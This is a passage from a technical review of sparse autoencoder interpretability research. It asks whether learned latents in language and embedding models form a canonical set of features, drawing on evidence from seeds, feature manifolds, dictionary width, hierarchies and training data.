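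A linear classifier could also recognise unstable latents from their directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". The score was almost as high on runs the classifier hadn't seen. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

Unstable latents therefore share a recognisable region, but it has hundreds of dimensions. Agreement between runs over the whole region doesn't show that any smaller subspace inside it recurs.

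To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 features ranged over the whole space, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all at strength 1. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%, but the subspaces learned for them were more similar across runs than a random baseline.

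The uniqueness theorems do not apply to this data, because in a plane the spark condition holds only when one feature is active at a time, and each activation contains 1.6 of the 20 features on average.

But the true features in this data are 20 separate directions rather than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them from activations where exactly one unstable latent was active. They subtracted the other latents' contributions and clustered what was left, and the cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. The method relied on knowing that there were 20 features, and putting the new directions back into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Still, a subspace can recur while its directions vary even when the data have true directions, so the pattern in GPT-2 is not enough to establish that the subspace is the canonical unit.

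### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study curved features directly. Their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold present:

f(x) = Σ gᵢ(mᵢ)

The sum runs over the few manifolds present in the input, mᵢ is the position on manifold i, and gᵢ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the ordinary linear model. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold model for analysis and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

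An SAE captures a manifold if the same group of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the subspace has dimensions. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. In the cleanest form, called shattering, each stretch has its own latent and few are active together. In dilution, several overlapping latents are active at each point, and the total number of latents is far larger than the subspace requires.

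Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture:

- the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace;
- some k latents in the dictionary span exactly that subspace;
- no two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity as high as 1/(2k − 1);
- the SAE's error on the manifold is at most λ.

Then those k latents alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. The result assumes an idealised encoder, and a trained encoder may produce worse codes.

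For the circle, k is 2 and the limit on similarity is 1/3. Any two directions in the plane that are between 71 and 109 degrees apart satisfy this limit, so the theorem determines the plane but not the axes. The theorem also assumes that a compact group already exists. A dictionary with one latent per day violates the similarity limit, because neighbouring latents have a similarity of 0.62. The idealised encoder can also use negative coefficients, but an ordinary SAE uses only positive ones. Two latents can then reach only the wedge between them, so an ordinary SAE needs at least three latents for a circle around the origin.

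Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known manifolds. The SAEs came closest to capture at an intermediate k. With a lower k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and a higher k led to dilution.

They then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on prompts that varied one concept, such as the temperature or the year. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which indicates dilution. On the years curve, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade. This looks more like separate features for digit and decade than like tiling along a timeline, so the years curve may not be atomic.

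Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that their decoder directions aligned weakly, while their codes for points on a single manifold aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the shared geometry rather than individual features. Some of this agreement is inevitable because, as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The agreement is therefore evidence that the curves exist in the activations, but only weak evidence that they are the right units.

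Steering experiments provide evidence that positions on the curves affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues divided each concept's values into bins, such as ranges of temperature, and averaged the activations in each bin. They then moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next and recorded the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. The order is more informative than the smoothness, since small changes in activation usually cause small changes in output. Comparing steering along the curve with steering in a straight line across it would better test whether the curve itself matters.

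If latents tile a manifold, an analyst needs to work out which of them belong together. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

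exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero if latents i and j are independent once the activity of all the others is known. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution a mixture. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

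In Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. But a coupling can also reflect two separate concepts that often occur together, or a limit on how many latents can be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues regard the grouping as a workaround, because dilution makes the couplings less clear. A group found this way is a candidate for a canonical unit, but it still needs to recur in other runs.

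### Why the L1 penalty favours extra directions

Training may favour using more latents than are needed to span a feature's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this for the L1 penalty, assuming that a single feature evenly fills a sphere in its subspace and that the SAE uses the best possible codes.

For example, suppose two perpendicular latents encode an activation that lies on the unit circle, at 45 degrees to each of them. The loss is squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients. The best code gives each latent a coefficient of 0.66, for a loss of 0.136. Adding a third latent in the direction of the activation reduces the loss to 0.098, because a single coefficient of 0.95 replaces the two of 0.66. The third latent can stay inactive wherever it doesn't help, so the average loss falls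 even though the original two latents already spanned the plane.

The theorem holds in two or more dimensions for any added direction in the subspace that isn't parallel to one of the originals, provided the penalty is small enough. A related result shows that if a dictionary has fixed width and its spare latents duplicate the original directions, turning one duplicate by a small angle lowers the loss, so better optimisation wouldn't lead back to a compact set. As with the round Gaussian cloud, rotating the whole dictionary within the subspace leaves the loss unchanged, so the extra latents have no preferred position.

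This argument doesn't extend to TopK, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. A separate result applies to any SAE that can activate fewer latents for a feature than the feature has dimensions. If only one latent can be active at a time, reconstructing a circle with an error below 10% of the radius everywhere takes 32 latents with positive coefficients, and keeping the error below 1% takes 315. If two can be active at once, a total of three latents is enough to reconstruct the circle exactly.

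In the GPT-2 experiments, L1 SAEs disagreed between seeds much less than TopK SAEs did. This counts against the L1 effect as the main cause of disagreement, since it should make L1 SAEs disagree more. The evidence is not decisive, because finely tiled circles can pass the 0.7 threshold even when their latents are arbitrary.

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), replaces single directions with groups of them. Only a few groups can be active on an input, but coordinates within an active group are not penalized individually. A separate penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. For a single feature that fills a sphere evenly, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution assigns almost every input to one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. This solution is unique except for the choice of group and the axes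 inside it, which are arbitrary. The result is close to what a theorem about canonical subspaces would need to show, but it doesn't cover several features active at once.

A test in GPT-2 measured whether a small part of a dictionary could identify members of a family of concepts, such as the different weekdays. A classifier using one SASA group of six directions was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE, though SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse. In Mistral 7B, removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing control subspaces left it at 84.7% or higher.

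These results show that groups can be useful units, but not that they are canonical. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind of word in its own region. The group may therefore contain several features that happened to fit within the size Dalili and Mahdavi chose.

### Evidence for canonical subspaces

Evidence would favour subspaces over directions if it showed that the network's activations determine the subspace but leave the directions within it arbitrary. One test would be to rotate all of an SAE's latents within a suspected subspace, recompute the best codes and measure the loss. If the loss stayed the same at every angle, the activations would favour no particular set of axes. If the loss rose, they would favour certain directions, and disagreement between seeds could be a failure of training. The subspace should also be irreducible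 and recur across runs that reach equally low losses.

Large subspaces overlap even when they are unrelated. In n dimensions, a random r-dimensional subspace captures, on average, r/n of the squared length of any given vector. For a 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, that is 59%, and two such subspaces must share at least 132 dimensions. For a plane, the average is 0.3%. Any claim that runs share a subspace therefore needs a baseline from random subspaces of the same dimension, and that baseline is high for the unstable region in GPT-2.

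Even a rank-matched random baseline may be too easy to beat, because every run is likely to use the axes along which activations vary most. Claims about shared subspaces therefore also need the Gaussian control with matched covariance.

Apparent circles can arise from correlated one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes artificial data in which separate on-off features, such as the months, have probabilities that depend on a position along a hidden curve. Small autoencoders trained to compress these features arranged their directions according to the correlations. The same approach works with a figure of eight and a sphere. Finding such a shape in a network is therefore not enough to show that the network represents it as one feature.

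A recurring shape doesn't rule out separate features, because correlations in the data can make a geometric arrangement of separate features highly repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the patterns of angles between features in toy models trained from ten seeds. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two models' patterns was 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated and 0.92 when they were all correlated. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, it was 0.17 and 0.80.

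Inputs that combine distant values, such as a text about both January and July, could help to distinguish the two cases. If the two months are separate features in opposite directions, both can be active at once, and their contributions cancel, which puts the activation near the centre of the circle. A single feature that records a position on the circle can't produce an activation there. If activations for such texts often fall near the centre, the circle is probably an arrangement of separate features. If they stay on the circle and later layers use the angle, as the modular addition results suggest for days and months, it is reasonable to treat the circle as one unit, even if correlations in the training data produced it.

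## Stability when the dictionary grows

Training runs that differ only in seed all use the dictionary width the analyst chose. If the network itself determines a list of features, a latent in a narrow dictionary that matches one of them should reappear in a wider dictionary. Two studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a fairly narrow dictionary reappear in every wider one, and they argue that larger SAEs recover more of one fixed list.

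### Four things that can happen to a latent

A latent persists if a wider dictionary contains a match for it. It splits if several narrower latents replace it and no broad latent remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has latents for particular punctuation marks, such as commas and question marks, but none for punctuation in general.

In absorption, a broad latent remains but stops activating on some of the inputs it should respond to, because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for female names might stop activating on "Lily" once another latent represents that name specifically. In composition, latents merge, as when a "blue square" latent replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square".

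If a network has a canonical basis, every latent that already matches a feature should persist as the dictionary grows. Latents may split where a smaller dictionary mixed several features for lack of room, but the splitting must end once each feature has its own latent. If a broad concept such as punctuation is itself a feature, it should then have a latent alongside those for more specific features. Absorption, where a latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature, and composition, where one latent represents a combination of features, should both disappear once the dictionary has enough latents and enough of them can be active at once.

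How the count changes with width is therefore more informative than the count at any one width. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The rise with width is evidence against a canonical basis, but the rise with sparsity suggests that the limit on active latents may be partly responsible for the absorption.

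Merging also happens in dictionaries that are too narrow, and whether it lowers the loss on a given set of activations depends on the analyst's settings. *HiPACE* (2026), which calls this "absorption", derives when one shared latent gives a lower loss than several specific ones. Suppose r related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are active together, and each adds its own component of length α to a direction they share. A single latent for the shared direction leaves a squared error of rα², while r separate latents leave none. If the analyst sets a penalty of λ for each active latent, the single latent gives the lower loss whenever λ is above α²r/(r − 1).

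### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, each twice as wide as the one before. They kept the strength of the sparsity penalty constant, and the average number of active latents stayed close to 40.

| Latents | Average active | Squared error | Reduction from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
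| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

To find out what the extra latents do, they moved latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a procedure they call stitching. It has three steps:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the most similar direction in the narrower one. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
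2. Add the novel latents to the narrower SAE one at a time.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrower SAE with a similarity above 0.7. Then replace each linked group from the narrower SAE with its counterparts from the wider one.

By the end, the narrower SAE has turned into the wider one. The reconstruction error along the way shows which latents add information. If e is what the narrower SAE failed to reconstruct and v is what the added latent contributes, the squared error changes by

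‖v‖² − 2 e·v

If the narrower SAE reconstructed none of this content, e contains v and the error falls by ‖v‖². If it had already reconstructed the content, e·v is about zero and the error rises by about ‖v‖², because the stitched SAE's reconstruction includes it twice.

Novel latents tended to lower the narrower SAE's error when added individually, while reconstruction latents tended to raise it. One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity to it much above 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The wider SAE's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents from the wider SAE cut the narrower one's error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two SAEs' errors.

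Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure up to 12,288 latents, and both adding and swapping lowered the error on average. They found the same pattern for two Gemma 2 SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, using a threshold of 0.4. Different seeds can't explain the novel latents, because 94% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs of the same width had a match above 0.7.

The novel latents show that the narrower dictionaries are incomplete, which is evidence against treating any small dictionary as canonical. A larger dictionary could still be canonical, because novel latents would also appear if a canonical basis existed but had more features than the narrower dictionaries have latents. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, which suggests that the widest dictionary is incomplete too.

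Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the narrower SAE, as composition would predict. The similarity threshold makes it hard to tell how common this is. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three equally has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel.

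### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in wide dictionaries are atomic by training SAEs on the dictionary itself. Such a meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and learns to rebuild each direction from a few meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents active per direction.

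The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. For random directions, the best four of 2,304 random candidates would explain only about 5%, though a trained meta-SAE would do somewhat better. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance.

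The meta-latents also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly. They conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are often compositions of latents found in narrower ones.

This is good evidence that the wide dictionary's directions share parts, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" has no feature of its own. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so something else in the activation has to distinguish the two men. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could contain it. A network might represent Einstein with both the broader features and a specific one, and an SAE limited to about 40 active latents might combine them into a single direction.

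### Coloured shapes with six latents or nine

In the coloured shapes example, composition can reduce accuracy. Whether the nine combinations fit as well as the six separate colours and shapes depends on how the strengths of colour and shape vary.

Let the directions for blue and square be perpendicular, with strengths s and t. A "blue square" latent points halfway between them. With the best coefficient, it leaves a squared error of

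(s − t)²/2

If the two strengths are always equal, both dictionaries fit with zero error. Any other fixed ratio also allows an exact fit, with a latent tilted to match. If there are three possible ratios, three latents per combination are enough, for a total of 27.

Now let s and t vary independently between 0 and 1. The activation's average squared length is 2/3, and the "blue square" latent leaves an average squared error of 1/12, or 12.5% of the squared length. The six-latent dictionary still has no error. Adding more latents per combination can't remove the error while only one is active, because each latent can represent only activations along one line. The nine-latent dictionary therefore fits exactly only where Peng and colleagues' richness condition fails.

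An error of 12.5% wouldn't rule out the rival dictionary, since many SAEs on real activations leave about that much unexplained. The limit on active latents can also give the rival the lower error. If only one latent may be active, the six-latent dictionary must leave out either the colour or the shape, and its error rises to 25%, twice that of the nine combinations.

An L1 penalty favours combinations even when richness holds, just as it favours extra latents on a circle. For a blue square with strengths 1 and 0.5, adding a "blue square" latent lowers the sum of the coefficients from 1.5 to 1.21 without reducing accuracy. The L1 penalty therefore pushes an SAE with spare latents towards learning combinations, but a hard limit of two active latents does not.

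### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' claim that a small SAE recovers the most common features rests on a theorem they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of feature i, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all features after the m most common. The theorem is that an SAE with m latents recovers every feature for which

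pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the width or on the total number of features. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of guaranteed features gets longer, always starting from the most common. A wider SAE therefore keeps the features that a narrower one was guaranteed to find.

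The theorem assumes that activations are exact sums of K features and that the SAE can also activate K latents. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its width. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and feature strengths must vary over their whole range, much as richness requires.

The proof starts from a dictionary that contains only the m most common features. This dictionary's error is at most K times T(m), so a well-trained SAE's error must also be small when T(m) is small. If a feature is common compared with T(m), the SAE must then accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it. When an SAE accurately reconstructs a set of K features at all their strengths, some set of K latents must span nearly the same subspace as those features. The rest of the argument follows the uniqueness proofs, which intersect such subspaces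 to isolate single directions.

The number of guaranteed features depends on how fast prevalence falls. Suppose the i-th most common feature has prevalence proportional to 1/i². Then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). If C were 1, the guarantee would cover 64 features at 4,096 latents and 362 at 131,072. The number of guaranteed features grows, but it becomes a smaller share of the dictionary.

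The actual guarantee is far weaker, because the proof's value of C exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ even for K = 32. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover a much larger share of the features in simulations than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting that common features persist as rarer ones join them, but experiments are needed to measure how many features follow this pattern.

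### Persistence in two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested this pattern on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, with widths from 512 to 131,072 and k rising from 32 to 128. They counted a latent as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent in each wider dictionary at a similarity of at least 0.7.

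In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persisted in all five wider SAEs. When Peng and colleagues instead required the latents' activations to correlate at 0.7 or above, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Control runs changed the seed or raised k in the narrower SAE.

| Model | Latents | k | Match at same width, other seed | Match in every wider SAE | Match in every wider SAE, after retraining at k = 128 |
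|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 32 | | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 32 | | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 64 | | 38.9% | 41.5% |

At 32,768 latents, fewer than half of the Gemini directions persist, but only 54.5% reappear in another run of the same width (the seed column), so most of the loss is probably ordinary variation between runs. At 512 latents, the gap between the two rates is 33 percentage points, so many of the units in the smallest dictionary depend on its width. This fits the recovery principle, which predicts that very narrow dictionaries will mix features.

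Persistent latents were also more common in the data, as the theorem predicts. At widths between 16,384 and 65,536, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons.

The effect of k fits the theory less well. The theorem uses the same K at every width, but persistence was higher in five of six comparisons when the narrower SAE had a smaller k. One explanation is that a narrow dictionary lacks latents for many of the features in a text. If it must still activate up to 128 latents, it may use the spare ones for mixtures that depend on its width.

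Persistence alone also doesn't show that a latent is atomic. Latents that tile a curve can pass the 0.7 threshold at arbitrary positions, and the finer tiling in a wider SAE makes this easier. The Gaussian control is needed here too.

### Parents and children

Hierarchies need separate treatment because, as with "animal" and "dog", the activations can determine when a parent and child are active without determining the child's direction. Let a and b be the directions of the parent and child, and u and v their strengths. For any number t of zero or more,

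u a + v b = (u + t v) a + v (b − t a)

Both sides use positive coefficients, and v is positive only when u is, so each latent is active on the same inputs in either version. If a and b are perpendicular, the child direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the original when t = 1 and 0.45 when t = 2. Someone comparing directions would reject the second as a match, even though its latent is active on the same inputs as the original.

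Absorption corresponds to a negative t. With t = −1, the parent's coefficient is u − v and the child's direction is a + b. If parent and child are always equally strong, the parent's coefficient is zero whenever the child is active, so the child's latent alone represents both. If the child can be much stronger than the parent, the parent's coefficient would sometimes have to be negative, which the SAE can't produce. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary in this way and prove that a wide enough SAE then identifies when each parent and child is active, provided that the family is common enough and k is right.

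An L1 penalty changes this result. Setting t = −0.5 tilts the child's direction towards the parent's. The parent's coefficient then falls by 0.5v, while the child's rises by only 0.12v after its direction is rescaled to length 1, so the total penalty falls. Dorrell (2026) proves more generally, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that at an optimum of the L1 loss no latent is active only when another one is. The dictionary must therefore split or absorb a hierarchy, even if the network stores parent and child separately, so splitting in an L1 SAE is not evidence that the network lacks the broader feature.

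Trained SAEs don't always reach these optima. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on artificial data with nested features, where theory predicts that an SAE may merge parent and child features. No run merged them or recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but few latents matched a true feature.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with what they call a molecular model, in which learned latents are "molecules" made of atomic features. Take a parent feature for pets with two children, dogs and cats:

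- With one latent, the SAE learns mainly the pet direction, with a little of each child mixed in. The latent is active for every pet.
- With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No latent is active for every pet, so the parent seems to have disappeared.
- With three latents, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately, and the parent returns.

The third solution needs two active latents per input. If the SAE can activate only one for this family, it will keep representing the combinations, no matter how wide it is.

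They tested this with features for the first letters of a word. In each Gemini dictionary, they chose the latent that best detected words starting with "a", then measured how many words with particular two-letter beginnings it detected.

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

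At 2,048 latents, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad "a" latent on most words with those prefixes, and their directions contained a large share of the "a" direction. At 131,072, the specific latents were still there, but the broad latent covered the whole family again. Among the latents chosen to detect "a" prefixes, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as the model predicts if the shared part has moved into its own latent.

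The parent's return fits the theory, but k rose along with the width, from 32 at 2,048 latents to 128 at 131,072. When Peng and colleagues also set k to 128 in the narrower SAEs, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. The higher k may therefore also explain the parent's return, and they ran no control with k = 32 in the widest dictionaries to rule this out.

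They also looked for broader hierarchies of words, places and species by choosing the best single latent for each category and testing it on new examples. At every level, average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. With k fixed at 128, parents and children could still be compared across widths. Some improvement is expected because a wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from. The more useful finding is that parents and children coexist. In the widest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

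### How far the two studies disagree

The stitching and persistence results are compatible. Leask and colleagues measured how many latents in a wide dictionary were missing from a narrow one, while Peng and colleagues measured how many latents in a narrow dictionary survived in wider ones. Even if every latent persisted when the width doubled, half of the wider dictionary would be new. When the width grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues counted 657 novel latents, or 43% of the wider dictionary. Because this is slightly less than half, at least 111 of the other 879 latents must share their closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary with another latent, which could reflect splitting.

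The disagreement is about which latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues broke latents from a wide dictionary into parts that resemble latents from a narrow one. Peng and colleagues instead described one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary as a mixture of latents from the widest dictionary, including ones for the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. Both decompositions are valid in linear algebra, where the basic pair can be either "cat" and "car" or their sum and difference.

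In the "transform" case, the latents' activations give some reason to prefer the wide dictionary. A question about Autobots activates the latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary and the franchise latent, but not the latents for mathematics or electricity, so the parts vary separately. The broader concepts in the "Einstein" case also vary separately, since there are other scientists and other famous people. Both studies could be right about their own examples if narrow dictionaries mix features because they have too few latents, while wide ones combine features because too few latents can be active at once.

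Leask and colleagues' SAEs had about 42 active latents at every width from 3,072 upwards, while Peng and colleagues raised k, the limit on active latents, to 128. According to Peng and colleagues' account, "Einstein" is a molecule that would split into simpler latents if k were higher. No one has yet tested this in GPT-2.

Other differences make it risky to apply either result to the other setting. An activation in GPT-2's residual stream belongs to one token and feeds later layers, whereas an embedding summarises a whole text and is the model's final output. The dictionary in the meta-SAE experiment had 64 latents per dimension, compared with 43 for the widest Gemini dictionary and 32 for the widest Nemotron one, so splitting or composition could resume in wider dictionaries for the embedding models.

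A direct test would be to train SAEs on one language model's residual stream, vary width and k separately, and apply a meta-SAE to the widest dictionaries. If the latents stopped decomposing as k rose, composition would result from the sparsity setting. If they still decomposed into the same broad parts, the case against atomic latents would be much stronger.

### When splitting would never end

Dorrell shows that with an L1 penalty and no limit on width, the best dictionary has a separate latent for every direction in which an activation points, rather than settling on a list of atomic features. This counts against the 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover the true features, at least for SAEs with this penalty. The exact result requires about N²/2 latents for N activations, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 90 million activations, so it shows what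 the penalty favours as the dictionary grows, not how any real SAE behaves.

If some features are curved, splitting could continue at every realistic dictionary width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing latents among features. One latent is enough for a feature with a single direction, but a feature manifold can keep absorbing latents because each one tiles the manifold more finely and slightly lowers the loss.

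In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to 1/n^β. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly, so rare features contribute little. A small β means that extra latents on a common manifold continue to help. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

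N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 give an exponent of 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Such a dictionary would keep growing without becoming complete, and most of its latents would represent arbitrary positions on the same manifold.

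Whether this happens depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the origin also varied, as it would if a feature occurred at different strengths, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis, and splitting stopped.

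The encoder is a likely reason for this difference. A latent can use a threshold to respond only to a small patch of a sphere, but if examples vary in strength, the threshold excludes weak ones inside the patch and admits strong ones outside it. Dorrell's idealised codes do not have this restriction. An SAE with a more flexible encoder might therefore keep splitting latents where an ordinary one stops. If so, the end of splitting would not show that the latents are atomic.

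Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the unfavourable regime. Fine tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical neighbours, but they found few in the Gemma 2 SAEs. In one of these SAEs, every latent with a similarity above 0.97 to its nearest neighbour had a neighbour that never fired. They found many more close neighbours in an SAE on an image model, though those could be duplicates.

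Their estimate of α is uncertain. In two Gemma 2 SAEs, the frequency of latents ranked between 100 and 10,000 fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. From this they infer that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these measurements imply a negative α, and α can't be negative in their model. The measured exponents are also too small for the recovery principle, whose guarantee for a power law requires an exponent above 1. Latent frequencies may be a poor guide to feature frequencies, since splitting, absorption and composition all change how often a latent is active.

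## Agreement across data, autoencoder designs and separately trained networks

Dictionaries that differ only in seed or width still come from the same text, the same SAE design and the same network. Changing the text tests whether the latents depend on which inputs the analyst used. Changing the design tests whether they depend on an assumption about the shape of features. Training an SAE on another network tests whether networks share features, which a canonical basis doesn't require.

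### Different training text

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, separately for the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. The largest collection contained 13 datasets, mostly questions and answers. The other four came from splitting twelve of those datasets in two, once by whether they were built from Wikipedia and once at random. Any two SAEs for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, counting directions as shared if their similarity was at least 0.7. The corresponding PCA dictionaries shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by their activations on the same texts, the SAEs shared between 22% and 61% of them.

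Eight of the ten pairs of collections have datasets in common, because the largest collection contains all the others and each half of one split overlaps with both halves of the other. For example, the Wikipedia half and one of the random halves have three datasets in common, which supply 74% of the first and 84% of the second. The remaining two pairs, the two halves of each split, have no dataset in common but still share at least 26% of their directions, the minimum for any pair. The highest percentages of shared directions may come from pairs with overlapping text. The Wikipedia split is the harder test, because the two random halves both include datasets built from Wikipedia and so resemble each other more.

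PCA is a weak baseline for this comparison because a small change in the data can rotate two components with nearly equal variance. Many of the thousands of components in these models are probably this close in variance to another, so they could fail to match even if the two collections had similar content. SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as each collection would be a better baseline.

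Agreement between seeds on the same text sets a rough ceiling for agreement across collections. In the Gemini seed comparisons, agreement between seeds was 87% at 4,096 latents and 55% at 32,768, so it is probably between those figures at 16,384. The best result across collections, 59%, may therefore be close to the ceiling, while 26% is far below it.

The recovery principle predicts this kind of partial overlap, because two SAEs should share the features that are common in both collections. A feature for protein folding that occurs in one text per thousand in the first collection and one per million in the second would probably get a latent only in the first SAE. To test this, Peng and colleagues took the pairs of SAEs trained on collections with no datasets in common and scored each latent by how often it was active in the collection where it was rarer. Latents with a match scored higher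 than latents without one in 84% to 93% of pairwise comparisons.

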